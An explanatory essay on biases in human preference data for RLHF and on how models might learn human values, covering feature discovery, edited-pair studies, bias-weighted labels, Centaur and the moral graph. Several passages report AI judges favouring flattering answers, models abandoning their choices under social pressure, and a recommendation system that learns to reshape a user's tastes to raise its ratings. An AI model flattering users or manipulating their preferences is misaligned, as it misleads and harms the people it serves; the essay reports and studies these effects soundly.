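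In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) ignore the rejected answers when they select features, because they worry that features selected to predict people's choices would carry over people's biases. GPT-4o compares each preferred answer with five others and suggests features that set it apart. After removing duplicates and rare features, the researchers select features one at a time, each time adding the one that most helps a smaller language model predict the text of the answers. They then use GPT-4 to score answers on each selected feature, and fit a model that predicts people's choices from the scores.

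With 50 features, this model predicted 68.1% of choices in HH-RLHF, compared with 68.9% for a model that used 14 features written by experts. On a dataset of Reddit replies, it predicted 67.9%, compared with 65.9% for the experts' features. An automatic list of features can therefore predict choices about as well as an expert's list. It is less useful for finding biases, because a feature can help to describe an answer without affecting anyone's choice. The features from HH-RLHF include ending abruptly, saying "I think", and lacking a detailed description of the benefits of olive oil.

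### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can change only an answer's length to test whether people like length itself or the information that tends to come with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies this method to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

A language model rewrites an answer to add a feature, then rewrites the result to remove the feature. The researchers compare these two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original, because rewriting can introduce other changes, such as smoother grammar, that both versions should share. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the preferences of four reward models and three AI judges.

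The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The AI judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. On average, adding one of the five features made people slightly less likely to prefer an answer (a correlation of −0.12) and made a reward model more likely to prefer it (+0.36).

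The reward models may have learned some of these preferences from weak patterns in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, jargon gave an answer no such advantage. One explanation is that people like expert knowledge, which jargon usually accompanies, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Another is that people notice jargon when it is the main difference between two answers, and then discount it. If so, the edited pairs would understate how much jargon influences people who are not looking for it.

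Edits can also change more than researchers intend. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says that exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The long answer is wordier, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and suggests jogging and cycling, so a rater who chose it might have wanted that advice.

The study uses the human majority as its standard, so it cannot count a taste that most people share as an error. Reward models favoured lists about as often as people did and disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of the pairs involving lists, so they did well by this measure, even if the human taste for lists is itself a bias. But a developer can also use these pairs to find biases in people. If two answers differ only in layout and people still prefer one, layout must have influenced them, whatever reasons they give. The stockings experiment used the same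 logic, but here researchers have the advantage of choosing the influence in advance. The method works only for features that somebody has thought of testing.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other one. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Unlike the AI judges, the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did, and the extra training widened the gap. The researchers count this as a worse result, though many developers would welcome a reward model that favours flattery less than people do.

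### Comparing raters' reasons with their choices

None of this shows whether raters know what influences them. To find out, a developer could compare each rater's account of her choices with weights fitted to those choices, as Morris and colleagues did with renters. If a rater's fitted weight on length was large but she said length made no difference to her, the developer would have found a bias she could not report.

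Movva and colleagues come close to this design. In part of the Community Alignment dataset, raters wrote why they preferred an answer. For 5,000 pairs of answers, the researchers had an AI judge check whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features on which the two answers differed. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the judge checked for four features that were not active for the pair. The researchers found the match surprisingly good, given how badly people had described their own reasoning in earlier experiments.

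A match is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because it shows that the rater mentioned a real difference between the answers, not that this difference decided her choice. If one answer is both more polite and longer, a rater who says she chose it for its politeness will produce a match even if its length persuaded her. The 39.6% of explanations that did not match are not clear failures of self-knowledge either, since many were short or vague, and some may have referred to qualities that the autoencoder did not pick up.

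The same dataset might support a stronger test. Movva and colleagues also estimated individual weights from a few of each rater's examples, which improved their predictions of that rater's other choices. Researchers could compare those weights with the reasons the same raters gave. Weights based on so few examples will be rough, though, and features that usually occur together, such as length and detail, are hard to separate in ordinary data. Giving the raters some edited pairs would help separate them, because an edit can change length without changing detail.

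### Checking the rater's condition

The methods described so far examine the answers, but a rater's choice may also depend on how she feels. A tired rater might skim, and one who has spent the morning reading violent material might prefer a more comforting reply than usual.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Suppose rested raters choose the more comforting of two replies 50% of the time, while distressed raters choose it 80% of the time. If raters are distressed during 40% of their judgments, they will choose the comforting reply 62% of the time. At β = 1, a reward model fitted to those choices would score the comforting reply about 0.49 higher than the other. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this gap, because they would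 share the bias.

The paper proposes a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a pilot study, but it does not yet show that distress changes what raters reward. It also acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare answers. People who compare answers could experience strain too if they also label harmful content, or if the comparisons themselves contain distressing material.

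Auditors would ideally know how long each rater had worked, when she took breaks and what she had read beforehand. Preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely any of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore suggest looking for traces of rater bias in the finished model. An audit would measure the emotional style of the model's replies, including how quickly and strongly they validate the user's feelings. The researchers still have to show that these measurements are reliable. Even then, a model might write emotional replies because its developer wanted a warm assistant or because its training text contained many of them.

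A company that employs raters could test whether fatigue or distress changes their preferences by showing them the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, or after distressing and neutral tasks. This would be an ordinary repeated-question check, except that the company would choose when to repeat the questions. It would reveal preferences that change with a rater's fatigue or distress, but not biases that stay constant.

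### Discounting choices that look biased

Once a developer can recognise a biased choice, the next problem is what to do with it. Horter and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, keep every label but lower β for suspicious ones. An AI judge estimates the probability, D, that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the researchers then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In their main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which gives these values:

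| Judge's estimate D | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

When two answers have similar rewards, a label's effect on the reward model is roughly proportional to its β. Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer. With β = 1 for all four, the biased answer gets the higher reward. If the judge gives the three biased choices a D of 0.6 and the correct choice a D of 0.2, the correct label has far more influence than the other three together. With k this large, most labels have a β close to 0 or 1, so the method nearly deletes the choices the judge suspects.

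The judge has to score the rater's choice as well as the question. Many people get a trick question about probability wrong, but someone with statistical training may get it right, and that person's label is especially valuable. In a smaller experiment, the researchers reduced β for every label on questions likely to trigger a bias. The resulting model gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the answer the rater had chosen.

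The main experiment used the Mistral model described earlier, whose share of correct answers fell from 42.4% to about 2% after standard training on mostly biased labels. When the researchers trained it on the same labels with the adjusted β, it correctly answered 67.6% of 2,900 held-out questions. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the same method. The method became less effective as the share of biased labels grew. The Mistral model reached 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, and 53.5% with five biased labels for every unbiased one.

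The researchers simulated the biased labels, using questions with known correct answers. They also used those answers to choose θ and k, and to correct the judge on types of bias where it tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one. A developer who wants to know which of two condolence letters is better has no such answers.

The results also depended heavily on the accuracy of the judge, which identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. For the 21 types of bias where its accuracy was above 85%, the method improved the trained model by more than 80 percentage points over standard training. For the four types where it was close to guessing, the improvement was at most one point.

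Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that a bad judge did not make the model worse. But standard training had already reduced the share of correct answers to about 2%, so it could hardly fall further. If most of the raters had been right, a judge that mistook good choices for biased ones could have made the model much worse.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

Each of these methods needs a standard for telling a bias from a legitimate preference. Horter and colleagues had correct answers, the study of edited answers used the human majority, and Findeis and colleagues picked out the suspicious rules themselves. Even detecting plain mislabelling requires something to compare the data with. Wu found that statistical tests could detect when someone had reversed as few as 10% of a dataset's labels, but the tests required either several specially trained reward models or a model trained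 on data known to be clean, and developers do not normally have either.

AI judges learned from people, so they are not an independent standard either. The AI judges that preferred flattering answers more often than people did would be a poor choice for removing flattery from preference data.

Horter and colleagues reasonably reply that recognising a bias may be easier than avoiding it. Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, so a model that shows anchoring bias may still be able to spot it in someone else's answer, as people often can. In their smaller experiment, which covered eight well-known biases such as the gambler's fallacy, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. This is good evidence that strong models can recognise biases that textbooks describe, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise biases nobody has described, which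 raters and designers are both likely to miss.

AI judges may also give unreliable accounts of their own choices. Wu repeated the choice blindness experiment with fifteen language models, using 200 pairs of answers. Each model picked an answer and explained why, then received a message congratulating it on picking the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials, more often when their preference had disagreed with the original human label.

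These models did better than Wu's human participants, who missed 91% of swaps, but their task was easier because they could reread both answers and their own explanation in the conversation. When Wu had the models state a choice without explaining it, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the false statements.

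Social pressure had a stronger effect. When Wu correctly stated which answer a model had picked but said that the other was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched in 91.4% of trials. Many of the pairs were close, so switching was not always a mistake, but choices that change this easily do not reflect much of a preference. The models were older or smaller than those that leading developers now offer, and Wu did not test whether they could detect human biases. The result still suggests that a judge that is told which answer the rater chose may defer to the rater and miss the errors it is supposed to find. It is safer to ask the judge which of two answers is more biased without revealing the rater's choice, as Horter and colleagues did with their Mistral judge.

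A developer can try to avoid the situations that produce biased labels instead of correcting the labels afterwards. This requires a good idea of what triggers the bias, but not the estimate that correction needs of which choices it affected and how strongly. If both answers in every pair are the same length and contain no emojis, neither length nor emojis can sway the raters. If distressing material affects later judgments, the developer can schedule it separately.

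The drawback of avoidance is that a reward model trained only on answers of equal length learns nothing about how long an answer should be. It may still favour longer answers, as Wu's reward models tended to do even when their labels were meaningless. To prevent that, the developer could add pairs in which the extra words contribute nothing and mark the shorter answer as better, but those labels would record the developer's opinion, not a rater's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk of paternalism in their method, which lets a language model discount what people said they preferred. They defend it for cases where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally, but a preference for reassurance or for a longer letter may not be one of those cases.

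## What models can learn about human values

A model could learn to predict what people do, what they say they want, or what they would endorse on reflection. These often agree, since someone who orders tea usually wants tea and does not regret ordering it. Where they disagree, a model can be accurate about one and wrong about the others. Whether a preference for reassurance or for longer letters counts as a bias therefore depends on which of the three the model ought to learn.

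### Three things to predict

Suppose that most evenings a man opens a video app at nine and scrolls until midnight. When the app asks him at eleven whether he is enjoying it, he says yes. At eight the next morning he is tired and says he wishes he had gone to bed earlier.

| What a model could predict | Prediction for this man | How a developer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| What he does | He will scroll until about midnight tomorrow | Look at tomorrow's log |
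| What he says he wants | He will say yes to more videos at eleven and no at eight | Ask him at both times |
| What he would endorse on reflection | Unclear | No direct check |

When a man says in the morning that he regrets staying up to watch videos, that is one more statement made at one particular time, rather than his considered view. At eight he feels tired and no longer feels the pleasure he felt at eleven the night before, when he didn't feel the tiredness. He may also express regret because he thinks people should. To reach a considered view, he would have to learn how much sleep he is losing, think about what else he would do with his evenings, and ask himself whether the videos help him recover from work. He might then decide to stop, to limit himself to an hour, or to carry on without feeling guilty.

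Even sincere people say things that do not match what they do. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, discusses a smoker who announces that he is going to quit. At that moment he is only choosing whether to say the words, and the thought of being someone who quits is more vivid to him than the cigarettes he will miss. When he later reaches for a cigarette, its taste is immediate. Byrnes concludes that professed values lean towards what people like to see in themselves and what others approve of. He infers this from a theory of motivation, but if he is right, a model will learn a flattering picture of people from their statements and an unflattering one from their behaviour.

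### How well models predict people

Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 tuned on psychology experiments, is an attempt to predict human choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments range from risk-taking and learning from rewards to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Binz and colleagues rewrote each experiment as text. A participant's record might describe a choice between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, followed by the key the participant pressed.

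They then trained the model to predict only the key presses in the text, which makes Centaur a case of imitation learning. They measured its errors on people or experiments that were not in the training data, using the cross-entropy loss described earlier, where lower values are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the tuning | Specialist psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
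| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialist models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. In logical reasoning, its typical probability was only about 19%, though still higher than Llama's 15%.

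A model can predict each next choice well and still behave quite unlike a person. For example, a model could predict that the man will be doing in a minute whatever he is doing now. In a 16-hour waking day, it would be wrong only twice, when he opens the app and when he closes it, so it would be right 99.8% of the time. But if the model acted on its own predictions, it would either scroll for ever or never start.

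Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur for this weakness by giving it its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. People notice after a few trials and switch. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it switched less clearly than Llama and in some runs never switched. In a card-sorting test not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do, and it predicted people's choices less well than a specialist model did.

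The two groups partly disagree about a third task, in which people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as many points as people (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8) and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. Players can earn similar totals with different patterns of choice, so comparing the patterns is a more demanding test.

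Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method could fit data no human would produce. Binz and colleagues did find that the trained model was specific to people. In a set of economic games, it predicted human responses 64% of the time but an artificial player's only 35% of the time. That finding describes what Centaur learned, so it does not rule out that the same method could have fitted other data. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about someone taking part in one. The paper accepts that such a model may keep getting better at prediction.

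These objections hardly matter if the goal is only to predict what people will do, but they matter more for the other two targets. A model that continues the story does not separate what the person wanted from where he went wrong, so nobody can use it to identify his values.

Models can also predict individuals. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. A statistical model given only a person's Facebook likes produced estimates that correlated at 0.56 with the person's own answers, compared with 0.49 for friends who filled in a questionnaire about the person. The model's estimates also predicted some outcomes, such as drug use, political attitudes and health, and for a few of these they did better than the person's own answers.

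In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The model's answers matched people's answers 85% as well as people's own answers did when they retook the survey two weeks later. This comparison is sensible because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat.

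Both studies measured accuracy mainly against what people said about themselves. If someone wrongly believes that he is patient, a model that predicts he will call himself patient scores well. Only the comparison with outcomes such as drug use could show that a model's predictions contained information the person lacked, and predicting that someone is likely to take drugs does not show whether he wants to.

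### Why prediction does not settle endorsement

If a model predicted the man's evenings perfectly, the app could use the forecast to have a better video ready at eleven, or to suggest at half past ten that he go to bed. The forecast gives no reason to choose one plan over the other. Similarly, in the maze experiments by Shah and colleagues, the network that was better at predicting people's moves had learned almost nothing useful about their goals.

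A more capable model might also predict what the man would conclude if he spent a week thinking about his evenings with all the facts in front of him. But somebody has to choose which facts he hears, whom he talks to, which arguments come first, and whether he thinks about it on holiday or during a bad month at work. Each forecast could be accurate for its conditions and still differ from the others. Choosing the conditions requires a normative assumption, as does every other way of inferring what people want from their behaviour.

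The simulations could still be useful. If the man settles on an hour a night in 19 of 20 reasonable versions, the developer hardly needs to know which version is right. If he settles on an hour in ten and three hours in the other ten, the developer has learned not to be confident in either answer. The developer could check some of the forecasts by giving real people the time and information, but not forecasts about what someone would think after years of reflection.

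This makes it important to know whether reflection usually leads people to the same conclusions. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they disagree about what values are.

### Whether people discover their values

People often talk as if they were finding out what they value, as when someone says he thought he wanted a promotion but felt nothing when he got it. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) take such talk seriously and propose that the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure or unease, are evidence from which people learn about their own values, much as they learn about anything else.

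To explain what the evidence is about, Wentworth and Lorell describe a television showing a computer-generated video of an invented object. The object exists only in the video, but viewers can discover a scratch on it and correctly predict that the scratch will be there when the object turns round again. Harry Potter is real in the same limited sense, because readers can learn things about him and be wrong about him. On this view, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values concisely summarises most of the reward signals in their brain. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is an empirical claim and that people's reward signals may have no such summary.

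Their account distinguishes learning about a value from changing it. Someone who thinks he wants power may feel unexpectedly uneasy when he has to hurt others to get it. If he would have felt that unease at any earlier time, his values were the same all along and he has corrected a mistake about them. But if new parents feel differently about risk than they did a year ago, their values have changed.

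A commenter raised the case of rats, which dislike very salty food but come to like it when they are short of salt. It seems odd to say that a rat's values change whenever its salt level does. Wentworth and Lorell's test for a change of values is whether one set of values or two gives the shorter summary of the rat's reactions. The single rule "keep the body's salt steady" covers both reactions, so the rat has had one value throughout. If it began to seek salt whatever its body needed, the summary would need a second rule, and its values would have changed.

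The best argument for this view is that it explains how people can be wrong about what they value and how they can learn this from experience. A model could then help, for example by showing the man that he reports feeling better after evenings with friends than after evenings on the app.

Pleasures that people disown are harder to fit into this view. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as interference with the signal, like a television whose screen goes half blue, because drugs are known to disturb reward. Another commenter replied that some people say they love the drug, and thought that people describe a pleasure as their own or as an intrusion depending on whether they like the thought of themselves pursuing it. The man's enjoyment at eleven raises the same question. He might value novelty, or he might value rest and be using an app that is good at interfering with the signal.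 Two people could agree about every signal in his brain and still disagree about which he values.

His regret is just as hard to interpret. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), a later post by Wentworth, distinguishes what people actually value from what their culture tells them to value. The man may regret scrolling because he lost something he cares about, or because he has heard that it is a waste of time. Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right, today's AI systems learn from what people say and do, not from reward signals in the brain.

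### Whether reflection leads anywhere in particular

Byrnes thinks that people's desires shift as they learn and think, and sees no obvious reason for them to converge. In mathematics, he argues, people who accept a set of axioms are committed to whatever follows from them, however they prove it, but in moral reflection each conclusion can change how a person goes on thinking. Someone who decides early on to trust their intuitions will weigh every later argument differently from someone who decides to distrust them. People who start with the same views can therefore reach different conclusions, and some may cycle through the same views without settling.

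Different people are even less likely to agree. Byrnes supposes that nearly everyone has the same basic drives, including compassion and desires for revenge and admiration, but in different strengths. Answers to moral questions often depend on how people trade these drives off against each other. He therefore doubts that coherent extrapolated volition has one definite meaning. Under this proposal, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but equally reasonable ways of carrying it out could have very different results.

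Philosophers have argued for decades about whether fully rational people would all come to want the same things. Michael Smith, a leading defender of the view that they would, argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what we have reason to do depends on those shared desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that the earlier book was wrong about what makes our most basic desires open to criticism, and he looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent. He still holds that people can be wrong to want something.

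The strongest reply to Byrnes is that reflection can be reliable on central moral questions even if it is unpredictable on marginal ones. People who reflect in very different ways may never agree about how much scrolling is too much, but nearly all of them will still oppose torture. Byrnes says that his doubts do not weaken his wish for a future without torture and slavery. A model could be confident about values like these and treat the rest as unsettled, but nobody has measured how many of people's values are this reliable.

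A more radical position is that most values don't exist until somebody asks about them, so a model has no fixed target to learn. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which people's preferences depended on the form of the question. But people construct their answers from something already there. In Lee and Hare's study of snacks, most choices matched people's earlier ratings, which would be surprising if they invented each answer on the spot. The position is most convincing for unfamiliar questions, such as which of two greetings is more helpful, and least convincing for things people deal with every day.

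A model may not need a single exact account of human values. A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a post about learning human values, says that AI systems should study values as scientists study any complicated subject, with experiments, caution and a record of how uncertain each conclusion is, rather than look for one true formula for happiness and maximise it. This approach suits values that are unsettled as well as values that are settled but hard to observe. However, it requires the system to hold back when it is unsure, which ordinary training on a reward model does not teach.

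### Standards instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to align a system with. On this view, people form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or kindness, and a record of the final choice leaves these out. Two raters may both prefer a blunt answer, one because it is honest and the other because she enjoys seeing people put in their place. A reward model treats both choices the same way.

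Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one number can represent what a person wants. The man may value both his evenings of amusement and his health, yet have no rate at which he would exchange one for the other. If the two options were exactly equal to him, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly better video, should make him prefer it. If he is still torn, they were not equal, and he has no complete ranking. They suggest representing such cases with ranges of value instead of single numbers. When two ranges overlap, neither option ranks higher.

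Finally, preferences change and conflict, and the theory that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that each system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which involve more than giving users whatever they first ask for. They accept that learning a reward from preferences can suit narrow tasks, where people are willing to judge every outcome on a single scale.

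Under this proposal, users, parents, doctors and the company might agree that a video app should not take advantage of tiredness, and an auditor could check whether it does. Nobody would need to find out what the man truly wants from his evenings.

But people would still have to write the standards, and a committee that did not realise how much it liked confident prose would not think to warn against it. An assistant also needs to know what its user prefers to help him, so preferences still matter as evidence even when they are no longer the goal. The main advantage of a standard is that critics can read and dispute it, whereas raters' unnoticed tastes can stay hidden in a reward model for years.

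### People as the source of information

However values arise, something is a human value only if humans hold it. If nobody would approve of an AI's decision even after careful thought and with good information, the decision does not reflect human values, whatever the AI has calculated. On this argument, people are by definition the source of information about their values. They don't need to be good at introspection. Developers can also have people from different cultures deliberate together, pay people to think slowly, or have an AI point out contradictions.

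For instance, a group could answer questions about how an assistant should behave. An AI would then draft a constitution from the answers and show how it would apply in particular cases. The group's objections would reveal values that the questions had missed or exceptions that nobody had thought to mention. The AI could also ask for an explanation when an objection contradicted the group's earlier answers. People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state the rule it breaks, so reviewing cases would draw on knowledge that a written list leaves out.

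One objection is that a sufficiently good model could make the meeting unnecessary by predicting what the group would decide. That may be true in principle, but someone would have to check the predictions against real meetings before relying on them, and again later, because people's values change. A deeper objection is that careful deliberation is not obviously more authentic than a quick reaction. Some snap judgments express what a person cares about most, and the order in which a group hears the arguments can change its conclusion.

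*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduced the moral graph, an attempt to collect considered values on a larger scale. A language model first interviews a participant about how an AI should respond to a difficult request. The questions are meant to draw out what the participant would pay attention to in making a good choice, and to get past slogans to the concern behind them. The model then summarises the answers on a short "values card", which the participant can correct.

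Participants next see pairs of cards, each pair with a story about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on the other, and say whether that person has become wiser. Each "yes" becomes an arrow from the first value to the second, and the arrows together form the graph. For a given kind of situation, the system follows the values the arrows lead to. Suppose most participants think that someone who moves from "give clear instructions" to "help her find out what matters to her" has become wiser, and few think the reverse. The second value then ranks higher for requests of that kind, even if more people began with the first.

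The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest, although these participants had no extra votes.

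These results are good evidence that people who disagree about abortion can accept a common procedure, but much weaker evidence that the cards record what people value. The interviewer writes the card and the participant approves it, but people in the choice blindness experiments also approved and defended views they had never held. Researchers could test for this by altering some of the cards and counting how many participants notice. They could also repeat the interview a month later with a different language model and see whether it produces a similar card.

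Asking who has become wiser helps when some people have learned something that others can recognise as an improvement. If nearly everyone shares a blind spot, however, the arrows will point towards it. The test was also narrow, covering only three requests and one country. Later work by some of the same researchers, including *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), extends the idea more than it tests it, arguing for richer descriptions of values in institutions as well as in AI systems.

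### Overruling what people say

A system that aims to serve a person's considered values will sometimes act against what that person asks for. The video app might lock at eleven because it infers that the man would, on reflection, prefer to sleep. This is paternalism, and it does harm when the system is wrong.

Suppose that 300 of an app's 1,000 late-night users would, on reflection, want it to lock them out, and the other 700 would not. A model that classifies 80% of each group correctly would lock out 240 of the 300, but also 140 of the 700. More than a third of the people locked out would therefore be right to object. The app would have trouble identifying them, because users in both groups complain when they are locked out.

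Systems that rely on what people say they value can be paternalistic too. If Byrnes is right that people profess the values they would like to have, an app that holds a user to his resolutions puts his self-image ahead of his pleasures. That may be the right choice, but the fact that a resolution is more respectable is a poor reason for it.

Giving the man whatever he clicks on isn't neutral either, because it lets his wishes at eleven override his wishes at eight. The mildest remedies leave the decision with him. The app could show him how he rated similar evenings the next morning, or let him set a limit he can cancel after a minute's wait. If he cancels it every night for a month, that is evidence about what he wants, but not proof, just as a smoker's thirtieth failure to quit doesn't prove that he wants to smoke.

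Horter and colleagues would overrule raters only on well-studied errors of reasoning. This limit is reasonable for questions about probability, where someone can check the answer. But on a question such as how a person should spend their evenings, the case for asking them again is much stronger than the case for correcting them.

### Changing the preferences being learned

The methods described so far assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while a system learns about them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical framework in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the system does. The paper shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people in ways they may not want.

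For example, suppose the man rates an evening of documentaries at 6 out of 10 and an evening of short clips at 5. After 30 evenings of clips, his taste changes and he rates them at 9. An app that plans T evenings ahead, where T is more than 30, compares these totals:

Documentaries: 6T

Clips: 5 × 30 + 9(T − 30) = 9T − 120

The totals are equal when T is 40. An app that plans less far ahead shows him documentaries. One that plans further ahead spends a month showing him clips he likes less, because his ratings will be high enough after his taste changes to make up for it. The app is collecting high ratings, as its designers asked, though no one told it to manipulate him.

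A shorter planning period removes the incentive in this example, but Carroll and colleagues find that it helps only partly in general. It also prevents a system from doing useful things that take time, such as teaching someone a language. Another remedy is to judge every outcome by the preferences the man has now. He would then keep his documentaries, but the app could never introduce him to music that he would be glad to have discovered. Judging by his later preferences would justify almost any change that left him satisfied. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each one either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

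People also have views about how their preferences should change, which might help. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post distinguishes changes that people accept as part of a human life, such as the desires that come with puberty, from changes they reject, such as heroin addiction. An app could ask the man today whether he would be content to become someone who prefers clips. Many changes are harder to classify. Another commenter describes a child who grows up to love hard work because his friends admired it, but who might have loved puzzles if his parents had encouraged them. Looking back, the commenter is often unsure whether to endorse such influences.

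When a system influences people's preferences, it also makes the evidence about those preferences less reliable. After a month of clips, the app's prediction that the man likes clips will be accurate, and he will sincerely confirm it if asked. A system might even create a preference by telling a user that he already has it. In the choice blindness experiments, a secret swap changed which faces people later chose, and an assistant's mistaken claim about what a user likes might likewise become partly true.

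Developers can measure this kind of influence by giving a randomly chosen group of users recommendations that do not adapt to them, then comparing them with other users. They could ask both groups the same questions at the start and after several months. If the man's taste for clips grew much faster than that of similar users in the comparison group, the app was probably responsible. The developer could also ask him at the start which changes he would welcome, and judge the result by his answers, which the app would not yet have influenced.
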